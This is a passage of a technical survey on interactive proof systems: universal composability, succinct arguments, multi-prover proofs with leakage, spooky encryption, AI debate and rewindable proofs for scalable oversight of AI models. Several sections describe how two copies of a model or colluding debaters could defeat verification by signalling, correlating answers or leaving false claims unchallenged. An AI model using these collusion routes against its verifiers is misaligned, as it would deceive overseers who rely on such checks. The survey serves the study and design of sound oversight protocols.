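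Canetti, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yehuda Lindell extended the result to broad classes of two-party tasks. For instance, suppose one party has an input *v* and the other should learn only *f*(*v*). Without setup, this is possible only if the second party could efficiently find an input that gives the same result. The zero-knowledge functionality has this form. It takes a statement and a witness and outputs the message that the statement is true, so inverting it means finding a witness.

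Lindell showed that for many tasks, excluding other protocols and running only sessions of a single one does not make security easier to achieve. If a task lets one party send the other a bit, an attacker can use some sessions to carry the messages of any other protocol, which recreates the setting the designer wanted to exclude. Like his limit on concurrent non-malleable proofs, the result applies when parties choose their inputs in response to earlier outputs.

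Despite these results, the bound *s* · δ still holds for verifiers with fresh coins and no secrets. But without setup, such a verifier can't have soundness together with zero knowledge and witness extraction in arbitrary environments.

### What each way out costs

An honest majority would also be enough, but a two-party protocol has no honest majority once one party cheats. The other solutions give the simulator some advantage over a real attacker or restrict the environment.

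| Way out | What the simulator can do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Common reference string | Create the string together with a matching secret key | Everyone has to trust whoever creates the string |
| Registered keys | Use the secret keys behind the parties' public keys | Authorities have to check that each party knows its secret key |
| Tamper-proof hardware | See what a party loads into a device or asks it | Parties have to exchange devices and trust that nobody can open them |
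| A fixed limit on sessions | Use the attacker's program for a known number of sessions | The guarantee covers only sessions of the same protocol, up to the limit |
| More than polynomial time | Solve puzzles that are too hard for an attacker | Other protocols may lose part of their protection |

*Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) uses a common reference string, and its constructions need only standard hardness assumptions. For proofs, the string can contain a public encryption key. The prover encrypts its witness under this key and proves that the ciphertext contains a valid witness. In the ideal run, the simulator creates the string, so it has the secret key and can decrypt the witness, which an ordinary verifier can't do.

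In the real run, nobody should have this key. Whoever creates the string could keep the key and use it to read every witness and, in many systems, to forge proofs. The cryptocurrency Zcash had several parties generate its string jointly so that nobody had to trust any one of them. Researchers later discovered that anyone with a record of the procedure could break soundness and spend the same coins twice. *Universally Composable SNARKs with Transparent Setup without Programmable Random Oracle*, by Badertscher, Campanelli and colleagues, describes this case.

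Boaz Barak, Canetti, Jesper Buus Nielsen and Rafael Pass showed in 2004 that different parties can register their keys with different authorities, so no single authority needs everyone's full trust. In the bare public-key model, by contrast, nobody checks whether a party knows its secret key, and the simulator has to extract it by rewinding.

The design has to include a limit on the number of sessions. Lindell proved that, for a large class of tasks, a protocol that stays secure in *m* concurrent sessions must send at least *m* bits in each. For a million sessions, that is 125 kilobytes per session. In *Concurrent Zero Knowledge in the Bounded Player Model*, Goyal, Jain and colleagues instead limit the number of participants and allow each of them any number of sessions. Their zero-knowledge arguments remain sound in concurrent sessions, and the number of rounds grows as slowly as the designer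 likes. However, they show that Lindell's impossibility result still applies to general tasks.

If the simulator may run for more than polynomial time, no trusted party is needed. For example, if a protocol contains a 40-bit puzzle, the simulator can spend 2^40 steps solving it. But in the proof of the composition theorem, E′ runs copies of the simulator, so E′ is no longer efficient. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, restore the theorem by also giving the environment and the attacker controlled access to the extra computing power. Every other protocol in the system then has to withstand attackers with the same help.

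### One string for many protocols

The composition theorem requires the sessions to share nothing, so each session would need its own reference string. In practice, thousands of protocols use the same string or the same hash function.

Sharing the string with other protocols undermines the simulator's advantage, because the environment knows the string before the session starts and the simulator can't replace it with one of its own. This affects more than the proof technique. Suppose Alice sends Bob a one-message proof relative to a public string, and Bob shows it to Carol. Carol trusts the string, so the proof convinces her too. In the ideal run, Bob would learn that the statement is true but would have nothing to show Carol. The ordinary definition doesn't capture this difference, because a simulator that made the string could produce the proof without Alice. But Carol uses the public string,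 and Bob couldn't have produced a proof for that string without Alice.

In 2003, Canetti and Tal Rabin analyzed sessions of one protocol that share a setup. In 2007, Canetti, Yevgeniy Dodis, Pass and Shabsi Walfish let the environment use the setup directly, so that arbitrary other protocols can share it too. Under their stricter definition, a common reference string is no longer enough for commitments or zero-knowledge proofs. Having each party register keys is enough, because registration gives the simulator information that is not public.

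Hash functions raise the same problem. Security proofs often replace a hash function with a random oracle, a random function that everyone can query. If the oracle belongs to one session, the simulator can choose its answers so that a fake proof verifies. If all sessions share the oracle, the simulator can still see the attacker's queries but can't choose the answers. Badertscher and colleagues recall that one-message zero-knowledge proofs are impossible with this shared oracle alone.

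One solution lets anyone set the random oracle's answers at points that nobody has queried yet, but also lets the parties to a session check whether an answer was set this way. An honest verifier rejects any proof that depends on such an answer, so a cheating prover gains nothing by setting one. In the ideal run, the simulator handles these checks, so it can set answers itself and report that they were not set.

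### Short proofs that hide a long witness

Blockchains and other large systems use arguments called zkSNARKs, which consist of one short message and take little work to check. Security proofs for zkSNARKs usually extract the witness by rewinding the prover or examining its program, but universal composability doesn't allow either method.

Encrypting the witness solves this but makes the proof at least as long as the witness. *Witness-Succinct Universally-Composable SNARKs* (Ganesh, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses hash queries, which the simulator can see even though they aren't in the proof.

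The prover treats the witness as the coefficients of a polynomial and sends a short commitment to it. It must also hash many values of the polynomial. With the witness 3, 5, for example, the polynomial is 3 + 5*X*, and its values at 1 and 2 are 8 and 13. The simulator sees both values among the hash queries and recovers the line through them, and with it the witness. A real verifier sees only the finished proof. (The actual protocol adds random coefficients so that the values a verifier sees reveal nothing.)

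The verifier must check that the prover has hashed enough correct values. In a simplified version, a witness with *d* coefficients requires 2*d* values, and the verifier checks 128 of them at random. If fewer than *d* are correct, the prover passes with probability below 2^-128. Opening these values from a hash tree would make the proof grow slowly with the size of the witness. To avoid this growth, Ganesh and colleagues have the prover search for values whose hashes meet a rare condition. A prover that finds them has almost certainly tried enough others for the simulator to recover the polynomial. The proofs have constant size, but the search takes the prover extra time.

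*zkSNARKs in the ROM with Unconditional UC-Security* (Chiesa and Fenzi, 2024) shows that some existing systems need no such addition. The paper covers Silvio Micali's original construction and a later one that many deployed systems follow. In Micali's construction, the prover writes a long proof that a verifier can check at a few random places. The prover commits to this proof with a hash tree, uses the hash function to choose the places, and opens them. The simulator sees all the hash queries used to build the tree, so it can reconstruct the long proof and extract the witness.

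The two authors also calculate the error. If an attacker makes *q* hash queries and submits ℓ proofs, the probability that the verifier accepts one of them without the simulator finding a witness is roughly at most

ℓ · ((*q* + 1) · κ + μ),

where κ is the error of the long proof and μ is the chance of cheating the hash tree. The factor *q* + 1 accounts for private retries. With 2^80 queries, κ = 2^-160 and 256-bit hashes, μ is about 2^-95 and the error for one proof about 2^-80. For a million proofs, it is 2^-60. The bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, as long as the number of queries is limited.

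Later work extends such results to other widely used systems. *The Brave New World of Global Generic Groups and UC-Secure Zero-Overhead SNARKs* (2024) covers Groth16. *What a Wonderful World* (Anthoine, Fiore and Pancholi, 2026) covers Plonk and Marlin, using a list of mostly standard properties that designers can also check for other systems. *Universally Composable Succinct Vector Commitments and Applications* (Canetti and Chen, 2025) provides building blocks for new designs and a shared random oracle that avoids a weakness in earlier versions.

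| Result | System | Change to the system | Idealisation in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesh and colleagues | Any suitable zkSNARK | Adds a commitment and a search | Shared random oracle, plus the original system's setup |
| Chiesa and Fenzi | Micali's construction and its successor | None | Shared random oracle whose answers parties can set and check |
| *The Brave New World of Global Generic Groups and UC-Secure Zero-Overhead SNARKs* | Groth16 | No significant overhead | Shared group in which attackers can use only the group's own operations |
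| Badertscher and colleagues | A new system | Proof length grows with the logarithm of the witness length | Shared random oracle whose answers nobody can set |
| Canetti and Chen | A variant of Micali's construction | Modular redesign | A new shared random oracle |
| Anthoine and colleagues | Plonk and Marlin | None | Attackers build new group elements only from those they have received |

The system by Badertscher and colleagues avoids the impossibility result by weakening the functionality slightly. A helper that runs in superpolynomial time produces the simulated proofs, but only for statements that come with a valid witness, so a cheating prover can't use it to prove a false statement. As with other such simulators, protocols in the same system have to withstand attackers that can use the helper.

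The hash-based constructions are the natural choice for a designer who wants to avoid a trusted string. Groth16, Plonk and Marlin give shorter proofs but still need someone to generate their strings honestly. Universal composability doesn't remove the risk of a dishonestly generated string, because its security proofs assume the string was generated correctly.

### Correct according to the specification

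A protocol that realises a functionality also reproduces its mistakes. Canetti's framework guarantees correctness and privacy only to the extent that the functionality provides them. Suppose a programmer writes a check for graph isomorphism that requires every line of the first graph to map to a line of the second, but forgets to require that different points map to different points. The check then accepts four points in a row as isomorphic to a central point joined to three others, because the first and third points can map to two of the outer points while the second and fourth both map to the centre. A universally composable argument that realises this functionality would prove the false claim every time.

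A functionality can also permit things its users don't expect. The usual functionality for one-message proofs accepts a recorded statement and proof from anyone who presents them. That suits a public record of transactions, but in a login it would admit anyone who had copied the proof. The functionality also doesn't link the witnesses used in different sessions, so a verifier can still combine true statements into a false conclusion, as with the two colourings of three points.

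The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that its model leaves out. Designers can add leaks through power consumption or timing to the model, or allow an attacker to take over a party halfway through the protocol. For example, a verifier on a virtual machine may satisfy the definition and still accept false statements after its operator restores a snapshot.

Real hash functions also differ from random oracles. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov built computations that contain the proof system's own hash function, and showed how to prove false results about them in a popular type of succinct argument. The attack works with any hash function the designer chooses, although the argument is sound with a random oracle.

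Programmers can also lose the guarantee by reusing secrets that the specification keeps separate. If Alice's identification card uses the same random number in two sessions, two verifiers can send different challenges and calculate her secret from the two answers, just as the security proof does by rewinding. The composition theorem doesn't cover these sessions because it assumes that each session uses its own random numbers.

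## What if soundness depends on provers that cannot talk to each other?

A prover that relays messages needs a channel between conversations. Some protocols assume that no such channel exists, which lets a verifier check far more than it could with a single prover.

In a multi-prover interactive proof, the verifier questions two or more provers about the same statement and compares their answers. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced the model in 1988 to obtain zero-knowledge proofs without hardness assumptions. The provers may agree on a strategy and share random bits beforehand, but during the run each prover sees only its own conversation with the verifier. Such a protocol has soundness error δ if no group of isolated provers can get a false statement accepted with probability above δ, even if all of them are dishonest and have unlimited computing power.

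Two copies of one AI model with the same weights and instructions can meet this condition, because identical weights amount to a very thorough prior agreement. Shared memory or a file that both copies can write to would break the condition if they could use it during the run.

A verifier can efficiently check more computations when it questions two provers that cannot talk to each other, as Kalai (2018) describes in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*. Two such provers can prove the result of any computation of *T* steps with one question and one answer each, and the length of these messages grows only as a power of log *T*. A single prover with unlimited computing power can efficiently prove only the results of computations that need little memory.

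### A colouring test with two provers

Suppose two provers falsely claim that a graph with 100 lines has a valid colouring with three colours. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) uses a consistency test that works as follows in this case.

1. The verifier picks one of the 100 lines at random and asks prover A for the colours of both ends.
2. It picks one of the two ends at random and asks prover B for the colour of that point.
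3. It accepts if prover A's two colours differ and prover B's colour matches the one that prover A gave for the same point.

In the single-prover version of this test, commitments stop the prover from changing its colours after it hears the question. Here, prover B's answers fix the colours instead. Once the provers have settled their shared random bits, prover B has one colour for each point, because it sees only that point. These colours form a colouring of the whole graph, so at least one line has the same colour at both ends.

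The verifier picks such a line with probability at least 1/100. Prover A has to name two different colours for its ends, so at least one of them differs from prover B's colour for that end. The verifier asks about that end with probability at least 1/2, so it catches isolated provers with probability at least 1/200 in each run.

If the provers can talk to each other, the verifier never catches them, because prover A can tell prover B which line it received and which colours it named. Prover B then repeats the right colour.

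If the provers are isolated during each run, 5,532 sequential runs bring the error below 2^-40. The provers may talk between runs because the verifier chooses fresh questions each time. Ran Raz proved that the error also falls exponentially when the verifier asks the questions for all the runs at once, but the guaranteed rate is lower.

### How many bits can leak?

A single bit sent between the provers can break the colouring test. Suppose the graph can be properly coloured with nine colours. The provers write each of the nine as a pair of ordinary colours, such as red-blue. The first entries give one colouring of the graph with three colours, and the second entries give another. Neither is valid, but two points joined by a line have different pairs, so their colours differ in at least one of the two colourings. When prover A receives a line, it picks a colouring in which the line's two ends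 differ and sends prover B one bit to identify it. The provers then pass every time.

Asadi and colleagues study protocols that stay sound when the provers exchange up to ℓ bits during the run. Let *p* be the probability that such provers get a false statement accepted. The guessing argument that limits what a prover can learn from verdicts works here too. Isolated provers agree beforehand on a random string of ℓ bits, treat it as the messages they would have exchanged, and give up if either of them would have sent something else. The string is right with probability 2^-ℓ, so

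*p* ≤ 2^ℓ · δ.

A verifier can tolerate a leak of ℓ bits if it first reduces the error for isolated provers well below 2^-ℓ. In the colouring test, each leaked bit requires about 138 more runs. To keep the error at 2^-40 despite a 20-bit leak, the verifier needs 8,297 runs instead of 5,532. The 20 bits are the total for the whole series, and a leak of one bit in every run would be far too much, as the two colourings show.

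Asadi and colleagues repeat the test in parallel to keep the protocol to one question and one answer per prover. For statements of length *n* in NP, tolerating ℓ leaked bits then requires questions of length proportional to ℓ · log *n* and answers of length proportional to ℓ. They prove similar results for the much larger set of all statements that two isolated provers can prove, and for provers that share entangled quantum particles. The leak can be as large as any polynomial in *n* that the designer fixes in advance. The theorems don't specify the constants, so they don't give exact lengths in bits.

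The verifier's questions must be longer than the information the provers can leak to each other. Otherwise, the provers could share their questions, and the verifier would in effect be facing a single prover.

The verifier can save some length by waiting for prover A's answer before questioning prover B. A leak then helps the provers only if it goes from A to B. By leaking ℓ bits, prover A can choose which of 2^ℓ prepared sets of answers prover B will use. Suppose that every possible set of answers satisfies at most a fraction 1/2^(ℓ+1) of the verifier's conditions. Together, the prepared sets then satisfy at most half of the conditions, so the verifier picks a condition that no prepared set satisfies with probability at least 1/2. If each condition involves two entries, the verifier catches the provers with probability at least 1/4.

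Three-colourings can't provide such conditions, because even a random colouring gives different colours to the ends of two thirds of the lines on average, so the construction needs puzzles with more possible values per entry. For a fixed number of leaked bits, the questions are then about 2 log *n* bits long, plus a smaller term. With questions this short, provers that talked freely could prove only statements that an efficient verifier could decide without them.

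### A channel that leaves no trace

Someone still has to make sure the leak stays below the limit. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem for their own protocol in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*. The protocol checks the output of SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. A proof that no such values exist can be exponentially longer than the formula, and the protocol lets a verifier check such a proof without reading it.

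In tests with formulas of up to 250 variables, their verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker, but the provers did roughly 150 times as much work as the solver. The protocol requires either two independent provers or one prover that answers certain questions without using its memory of earlier ones. Czerner and colleagues point out that the verifier cannot check either condition. They conclude that such protocols can provide safety but not security, meaning they suit a solver that may contain errors but not one an attacker controls.

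The colouring test shows why the verifier cannot detect communication between the provers from the transcript. Honest provers with a valid colouring can shuffle the three colours before each run. Prover A's answer is then a random pair of different colours, and prover B's answer matches it. Dishonest provers that can communicate can produce the same distribution of answers for a graph that has no valid colouring, so no statistical test of the answers can distinguish the two cases, however many runs the verifier observes.

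Evidence of isolation therefore has to come from outside the protocol. One possible source is the speed of light. Suppose a verifier has two stations 300 kilometres apart, asks both questions at the same moment and accepts only answers that arrive within a millisecond. Neither answer can depend on the question asked at the other station. But even stations on opposite sides of the Earth would allow only about 42 milliseconds, which is very little time for a large AI model to answer.

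### Encrypted questions and spooky answers

Cryptographers have also tried to imitate isolated provers with a single prover. Kalai traces the idea to a 1999 proposal by Ingrid Biehl, Bernd Meyer and Susanne Wetzel. The modern version uses fully homomorphic encryption.

1. The verifier prepares the questions for all the provers, encrypts each one under its own fresh key, and sends them to a single prover.
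2. The prover computes each answer inside the encryption, using only the question that belongs to it.
3. The verifier decrypts the answers and checks them as if they had come from isolated provers.

The method needs only one message in each direction. It also looks sound, because a prover that works on one question can't read the others. If the verifier replaced the other questions with encryptions of 0, the distribution of the prover's answer to that one question would not change noticeably.

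But this argument considers each answer separately, and a prover can also cheat by correlating its answers. Suppose that provers A and B each receive a random bit as a question and reply with a bit. They pass if their replies differ when both questions are 1 and agree otherwise. Isolated provers can satisfy at most three of the four combinations of questions. A device that receives both questions could toss a coin for A's reply and then choose B's reply to satisfy the rule. The provers would then always pass, although neither would learn anything about the other's question, because each reply on its own is a fair coin toss whatever the questions were.

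| What connects the provers | Highest chance of passing |
|---|---|
| A prior agreement | 75% |
| Entangled quantum particles | about 85% |
| Any correlation that carries no message | 100% |
| A communication channel | 100% |

A strategy is no-signalling if the distribution of any group of provers' answers depends only on that group's questions. Encryption prevents signalling, but it may still allow no-signalling strategies that isolated provers could not follow. In 2004, Cynthia Dwork, Michael Langberg, Moni Naor, Kobbi Nissim and Omer Reingold called such behaviour spooky and asked whether a prover could produce it under encryption. They were responding to a 2000 paper by William Aiello and colleagues that proposed the method for short arguments. Aiello's group had withdrawn the paper before the conference, but it still appeared in the proceedings.

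In *Spooky Encryption and its Applications*, Dodis, Halevi and colleagues (2016) built an encryption scheme that lets one prover correlate its answers to separately encrypted questions. They start from a scheme that allows computation on data encrypted under two different keys. To decrypt a result, the reader computes a number with each key, adds the two numbers and rounds the sum. Dodis and colleagues noticed that rounding each number separately gives two bits whose exclusive or is almost always the correct result. A prover can therefore take two encrypted questions and return two encrypted bits, each random on its own, whose exclusive or is any function of both questions.

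This breaks a version of the colouring test in which each prover gets a single point. The verifier sends either the two ends of a line, expecting different colours, or the same point twice, expecting equal colours. The cheating prover chooses the function that is 1 when the points differ and 0 when they are the same, and uses the two bits as colours. It passes almost every time, for any graph. Adding more copies of the test doesn't help, because the prover can attack each copy the same way.

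The scheme is secure as encryption if learning with errors is hard, and its keys depend on a common random string. A variant based on program obfuscation doesn't need the string and makes no errors. A verifier can't rely on ordinary encryption security to rule out spooky answers, although the attack doesn't prove that every homomorphic scheme allows them.

### Two ways to repair the method

Kalai, Raz and Rothblum's *Delegation for Bounded Space* (2013) keeps the encryption but requires a stronger multi-prover proof. It proves that the method is sound if the original multi-prover proof is sound against all no-signalling strategies, including those that are no-signalling only up to a tiny statistical error. A prover that cheated successfully would then have to signal, which would break the encryption. The theorem assumes that the encryption withstands attackers with somewhat more than polynomial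 running time.

The colouring test with single points doesn't meet this condition, as the spooky attack shows. Kalai and colleagues therefore designed a new multi-prover proof whose number of provers grows with the memory the computation uses. A year later, *How to Delegate Computations*, by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, covered every computation of *t* steps, with a verifier whose work is close to the length of the input.

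The repair limits which statements the method can prove. No-signalling strategies satisfy a system of linear constraints, so a computer can calculate the best one and find out whether the statement is true. The method can therefore prove the result of a computation the server has carried out, but it can't in general prove that a graph has a valid colouring, where the prover may know a colouring that is hard to find. The number of provers in the underlying proof also limits what can be proved. *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (2019) shows that with so few provers, a no-signalling proof covers only statements that one prover could already prove interactively.

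The verifier also needs its secret keys to check the answers. If it reused the keys across sessions, its verdicts could gradually reveal them, as happens with the reusable garbled circuit.

Alternatively, a designer can keep the test and strengthen the encryption. Dodis and colleagues define spooky-free encryption, under which a prover's answers are no better than those of isolated provers. Every non-malleable encryption scheme has this property, but non-malleability also stops an honest prover from computing on the encrypted questions. Dodis and colleagues construct a scheme that is both homomorphic and spooky-free, but they build it from zkSNARK-like arguments, which already provide the short proofs that the method was supposed to deliver. More generally, *Succinct Spooky Free Compilers Are Not Black Box Sound* (Brakerski, Kalai and Perlman, 2017) shows that a security proof for such a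 method can't treat the cheating prover as a black box if the messages are to stay short.

### One question at a time

A later method avoids spooky answers by sending the questions one at a time. In *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game*, Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2022) turn any test for isolated provers into a conversation with one prover. A test for two provers becomes a conversation of four messages.

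1. The verifier encrypts prover A's question and sends it.
2. The prover returns an encrypted answer.
3. The verifier sends prover B's question without encryption.
4. The prover answers it.

In the original colouring test, the prover receives an encrypted line, returns two encrypted colours and then names the colour of one point openly.

The security proof rewinds the prover to the moment after step 2 and asks it about every point in turn. The answers form a complete colouring in which some line has the same colour at both ends. The prover can't have adapted this colouring to the line it was asked about, because it couldn't read the encrypted question. A single prover therefore does at most negligibly better than two isolated ones, and the verifier again catches it with probability at least 1/200, minus a negligible term. If the prover received all the questions together, the proof would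 have no moment between the answers to rewind to.

The running time of the attack on the encryption in this proof may double with each bit in the encrypted question and its answer. If the question is one of 100 lines and the answer is two colours, the attack may take about 2,000 times as long. Tests with long questions may therefore require encryption that withstands attackers that run for more than polynomial time. The method works for any number of provers, with two messages for each.

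Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues designed it to check whether a machine is really a quantum computer. In the test with two random bits, a quantum computer can pass about 85% of the time, while an ordinary computer can't do noticeably better than 75%. Telling them apart requires soundness only against ordinary provers. If the prover may be a dishonest quantum computer, simple rewinding fails, as it does for parallel repetition.

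Natarajan and Zhang (2023) began to close this gap in *Bounding the quantum value of compiled nonlocal games* and used their results to verify quantum computations. Alexander Kulpe and colleagues then obtained a limit for all two-prover tests as the security level grows. *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) extends the limit to more provers, and *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) bounds the prover's advantage at each security level. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) generalises the method by allowing homomorphic encryption to be replaced with any protocol in which a server carries out a quantum computation without learning what it is.

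Asadi and colleagues suggest that a limit on memory could replace the encryption. If a prover can keep only ℓ bits of memory between answering prover A's question and receiving prover B's, those bits are the entire leak, and the bound for one-way leaks applies. However, memory is cheap, and they don't consider their current bounds practical. A verifier can try to reduce the leak to zero by restoring the prover's saved state between the questions.

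### Debate needs an honest opponent

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate depends on one of the systems arguing for the truth as well as it can. The systems read each other's messages, so they don't need to be isolated.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states this condition precisely. A protocol decides a question correctly if the debater with the true answer has a strategy that beats every strategy its opponent could use. The judge doesn't have to know which debater is honest.

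Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts the result or points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the computation is a circuit with *m* logic gates, the judge has to read about log₂ *m* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the input length, is enough to decide every question that polynomial-length debates with an efficient judge can decide.

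For the graph with 100 lines, Alice would publish a colouring and Bob would name a line with the same colour at both ends. If Bob is honest, the judge finds the error every time, whereas the test with two isolated provers may find it only once in 200 runs. But if Bob has agreed to help Alice, he accepts the colouring or names a line whose ends have different colours, and the judge approves the false claim.

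Separating the debaters wouldn't prevent collusion, because two copies of one model could agree beforehand which false claims to leave unchallenged. The two-prover test stays sound despite such an agreement, but fails if the provers can talk during the run. Debate stays sound even if the debaters talk throughout, provided that one of them is honest.

A judge can keep some protection against collusion by also checking a few randomly chosen steps. In the colouring example, checking one random line exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/100, even if Bob says nothing. But in a computation with a million gates and a single wrong step, one random check finds the error with probability only one in a million.

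## Can a verifier gain by rewinding the prover?

If an AI model runs on the verifier's own machine, the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first, so it can't adapt one answer to the other, and the verifier needs neither a second prover nor an honest debater. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Ziyi Guan, Yael Tauman Kalai, Ron Rothblum and Zoe Xi call a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof. Resetting a verifier with fixed coins instead helps the prover, which can learn the challenges in advance.

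### A prover without a past

Guan and colleagues describe the prover by its next-message function P, which takes the statement and a list of the verifier's messages and returns the prover's reply to the last one. Restoring a saved state and sending a new message is equivalent to evaluating P on the list for that state with the new message added. The verifier can evaluate P on any number of lists, in any order.

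Soundness has to hold for every function P, so the guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power. But it doesn't cover a prover whose reply depends on anything besides the list, such as a question the verifier asked before the restore.

A prover may also use random bits. The saved state must then include them, so that the prover is a fixed function for each setting of the bits. The prover's chance of success is the average of these functions' chances, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

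The colouring test shows why rewinding helps. Suppose a graph with 100 lines has no valid colouring with three colours. The verifier picks a random line, asks for the colour of one end, rewinds the prover, asks for the colour of the other end, and accepts if the colours differ.

The prover answers each question from the same saved state, so its answer depends only on the point in the question. The answers form one complete colouring, as with prover B in the two-prover test, and the verifier picks a line with the same colour at both ends with probability at least 1/100. If the verifier did not restore the saved state, the prover could pass every time by naming a different colour for the second end. The two-prover test guarantees only a 1/200 chance of catching the prover, because prover B confirms the colour of just one end. Reducing the error below 2^-40 takes 2,759 runs with rewinding and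 5,532 with two provers.

The same reasoning works for interactive oracle proofs, the starting point for most practical proof systems. In these, the prover sends a long string in each round and the verifier reads only a few entries. In the rewindable version, the prover keeps its strings. Let *r*₁, …, *r*ⱼ₋₁ be the messages that the verifier sends before the *j*-th string is due. To read entry *q*, the verifier restores the prover to that point and asks for the entry, so the answer is

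*s*ⱼ(*q*) = P(*r*₁, …, *r*ⱼ₋₁, *q*).

The string *s*ⱼ depends only on messages that came before it. A cheating prover in the original protocol could therefore compute and send all of *s*ⱼ, and the verifier would read the same entries and reach the same verdict. So the verifier in the rewindable version accepts a false statement with probability at most the soundness error of the original. The argument uses no commitments or hardness assumptions, and the prover doesn't have to write the string down, since it can compute each entry when the verifier asks for it.

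### Checking answers from an oracle

The main theorem concerns computations that consult an oracle, such as human judgment or a database. Efficient verification is impossible for some of these computations. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain that a cheating prover can use one false oracle answer and carry out every other step correctly. If the output depends on that answer, the verifier can detect the lie only by asking the oracle the same question.

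Guan and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. An early wrong answer may change the later questions, so the definition compares each answer with the correct one for the question actually asked.

The protocol has three parts.

1. The prover records every oracle answer and the result of every other step. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one entry of the record changes a constant share of the encoding.
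2. The prover shows that the recorded steps follow from the input and the recorded answers and lead to the claimed output. The verifier checks this by reading a few entries through rewinding.
3. The verifier picks *t* random oracle questions, recovers them and their recorded answers from the encoding, and asks the oracle the same questions.

If the claimed output is wrong but the record is consistent, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. A sample of *t* = (ln 6)/ε questions, rounded up, misses all the wrong answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t* ≤ 1/6. For ε = 10%, 18 questions are enough. The consistency check and the decoding each add an error of at most 1/12, so the total error is at most 1/3. Twenty-six runs with fresh coins, each starting from the prover's initial state, reduce the total error below 2^-40.

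For a circuit with *n* input bits, *m* output bits and *S* gates, one run uses the following resources, ignoring constants and powers of logarithms.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reading the circuit, once for all inputs | *n* + *m* + *S* |
| Verifier's work for each input | *n* + *m* + 1/ε |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | 1/ε |
| Prover's work | *n* + *m* + *S* + 1/ε |

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of *n* + *m* + *S*. Unlike in the proofs by Chen and colleagues, the verifier's work for each input doesn't depend on the circuit's depth, and the number of oracle queries doesn't grow with the number of levels at which the circuit queries the oracle.

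It is less clear whether useful computations are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgment should be robust, because people make mistakes. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but this may not be enough. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 questions, and a wrong answer to any one of them changes the output. Asking five people each question produces 5,000 answers, but three false answers to the same question still change the output. The verifier would have to sample about 2,250 answers, more than twice the number of questions in the original computation, to have a 5/6 chance of checking at least one of those three. Rewinding saves oracle questions only if no small group of answers decides the result.

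### Votes on handwritten digits

A large vote is a computation of this kind, and Guan and colleagues used one for their first experiment. They trained a small classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. This classifier is the oracle, which takes six pixels of an image and a candidate digit and outputs whether its prediction is that digit. Each circuit queries the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether more than half of the answers are yes.

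The table gives medians over as many as 50 images, for a single run with a soundness error of 2^-40.

| Oracle gates in the circuit | Verifier's oracle questions | Time to evaluate the circuit directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.31 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.69 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
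| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 0.23 s |
| 67.1 million (2^26) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 0.91 s |

The verifier asks between 74 and 80 questions across all circuit sizes. The number hardly changes because the circuits tolerate about 31% wrong answers at every size. The verifier becomes faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle gates, and for the largest circuits it takes about an eighth of the time. The prover takes about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

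Direct evaluation is unusually fast here because the researchers computed the classifier's answers in advance and only had to look them up. If a person or a large model had to produce each answer, asking 80 questions instead of 67 million would matter far more than these milliseconds.

The researchers used the first 50 test images for which the smallest circuit accepted the correct digit and tolerated at least one eighth wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often such circuits are robust. They point out that a verifier could estimate these majorities without a prover by asking the oracle about roughly as many random views as it checks in the protocol. The protocol is useful when a circuit processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and these circuits do neither. The prover was a conventional program that followed the protocol honestly, so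 the 2^-40 figure comes from the mathematical proof, not from tests with a cheating prover.

In the second experiment, which has no oracle, Guan and colleagues took Flock, which proves batches of hash computations, removed its hash trees and let the verifier rewind the prover instead. The prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For the largest batch, about a million computations, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. It no longer had to hash its strings, and it finished encoding only the parts the verifier asked about. It also ran at a security level of 40 bits instead of 128, since a prover can't retry in private while the verifier is watching. The measurements don't show how much each change contributed to the speedup.

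### One rewound prover or two isolated ones

Rewindable proofs and multi-prover proofs can prove the same statements, but converting one into the other may weaken soundness. To replace several isolated provers with one rewindable prover, the verifier labels each question with the number of the prover it is meant for, then restores the state that contains only that prover's conversation. This conversion doesn't increase the soundness error.

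In the other direction, the verifier puts all its questions to the first prover. It then picks one at random, sends it to the second prover with the messages that led up to it, and rejects if the two answers differ. If the rewindable proof has error *e* and asks *q* questions, the error of the two-prover version is at most

1 − (1 − *e*)/*q*.

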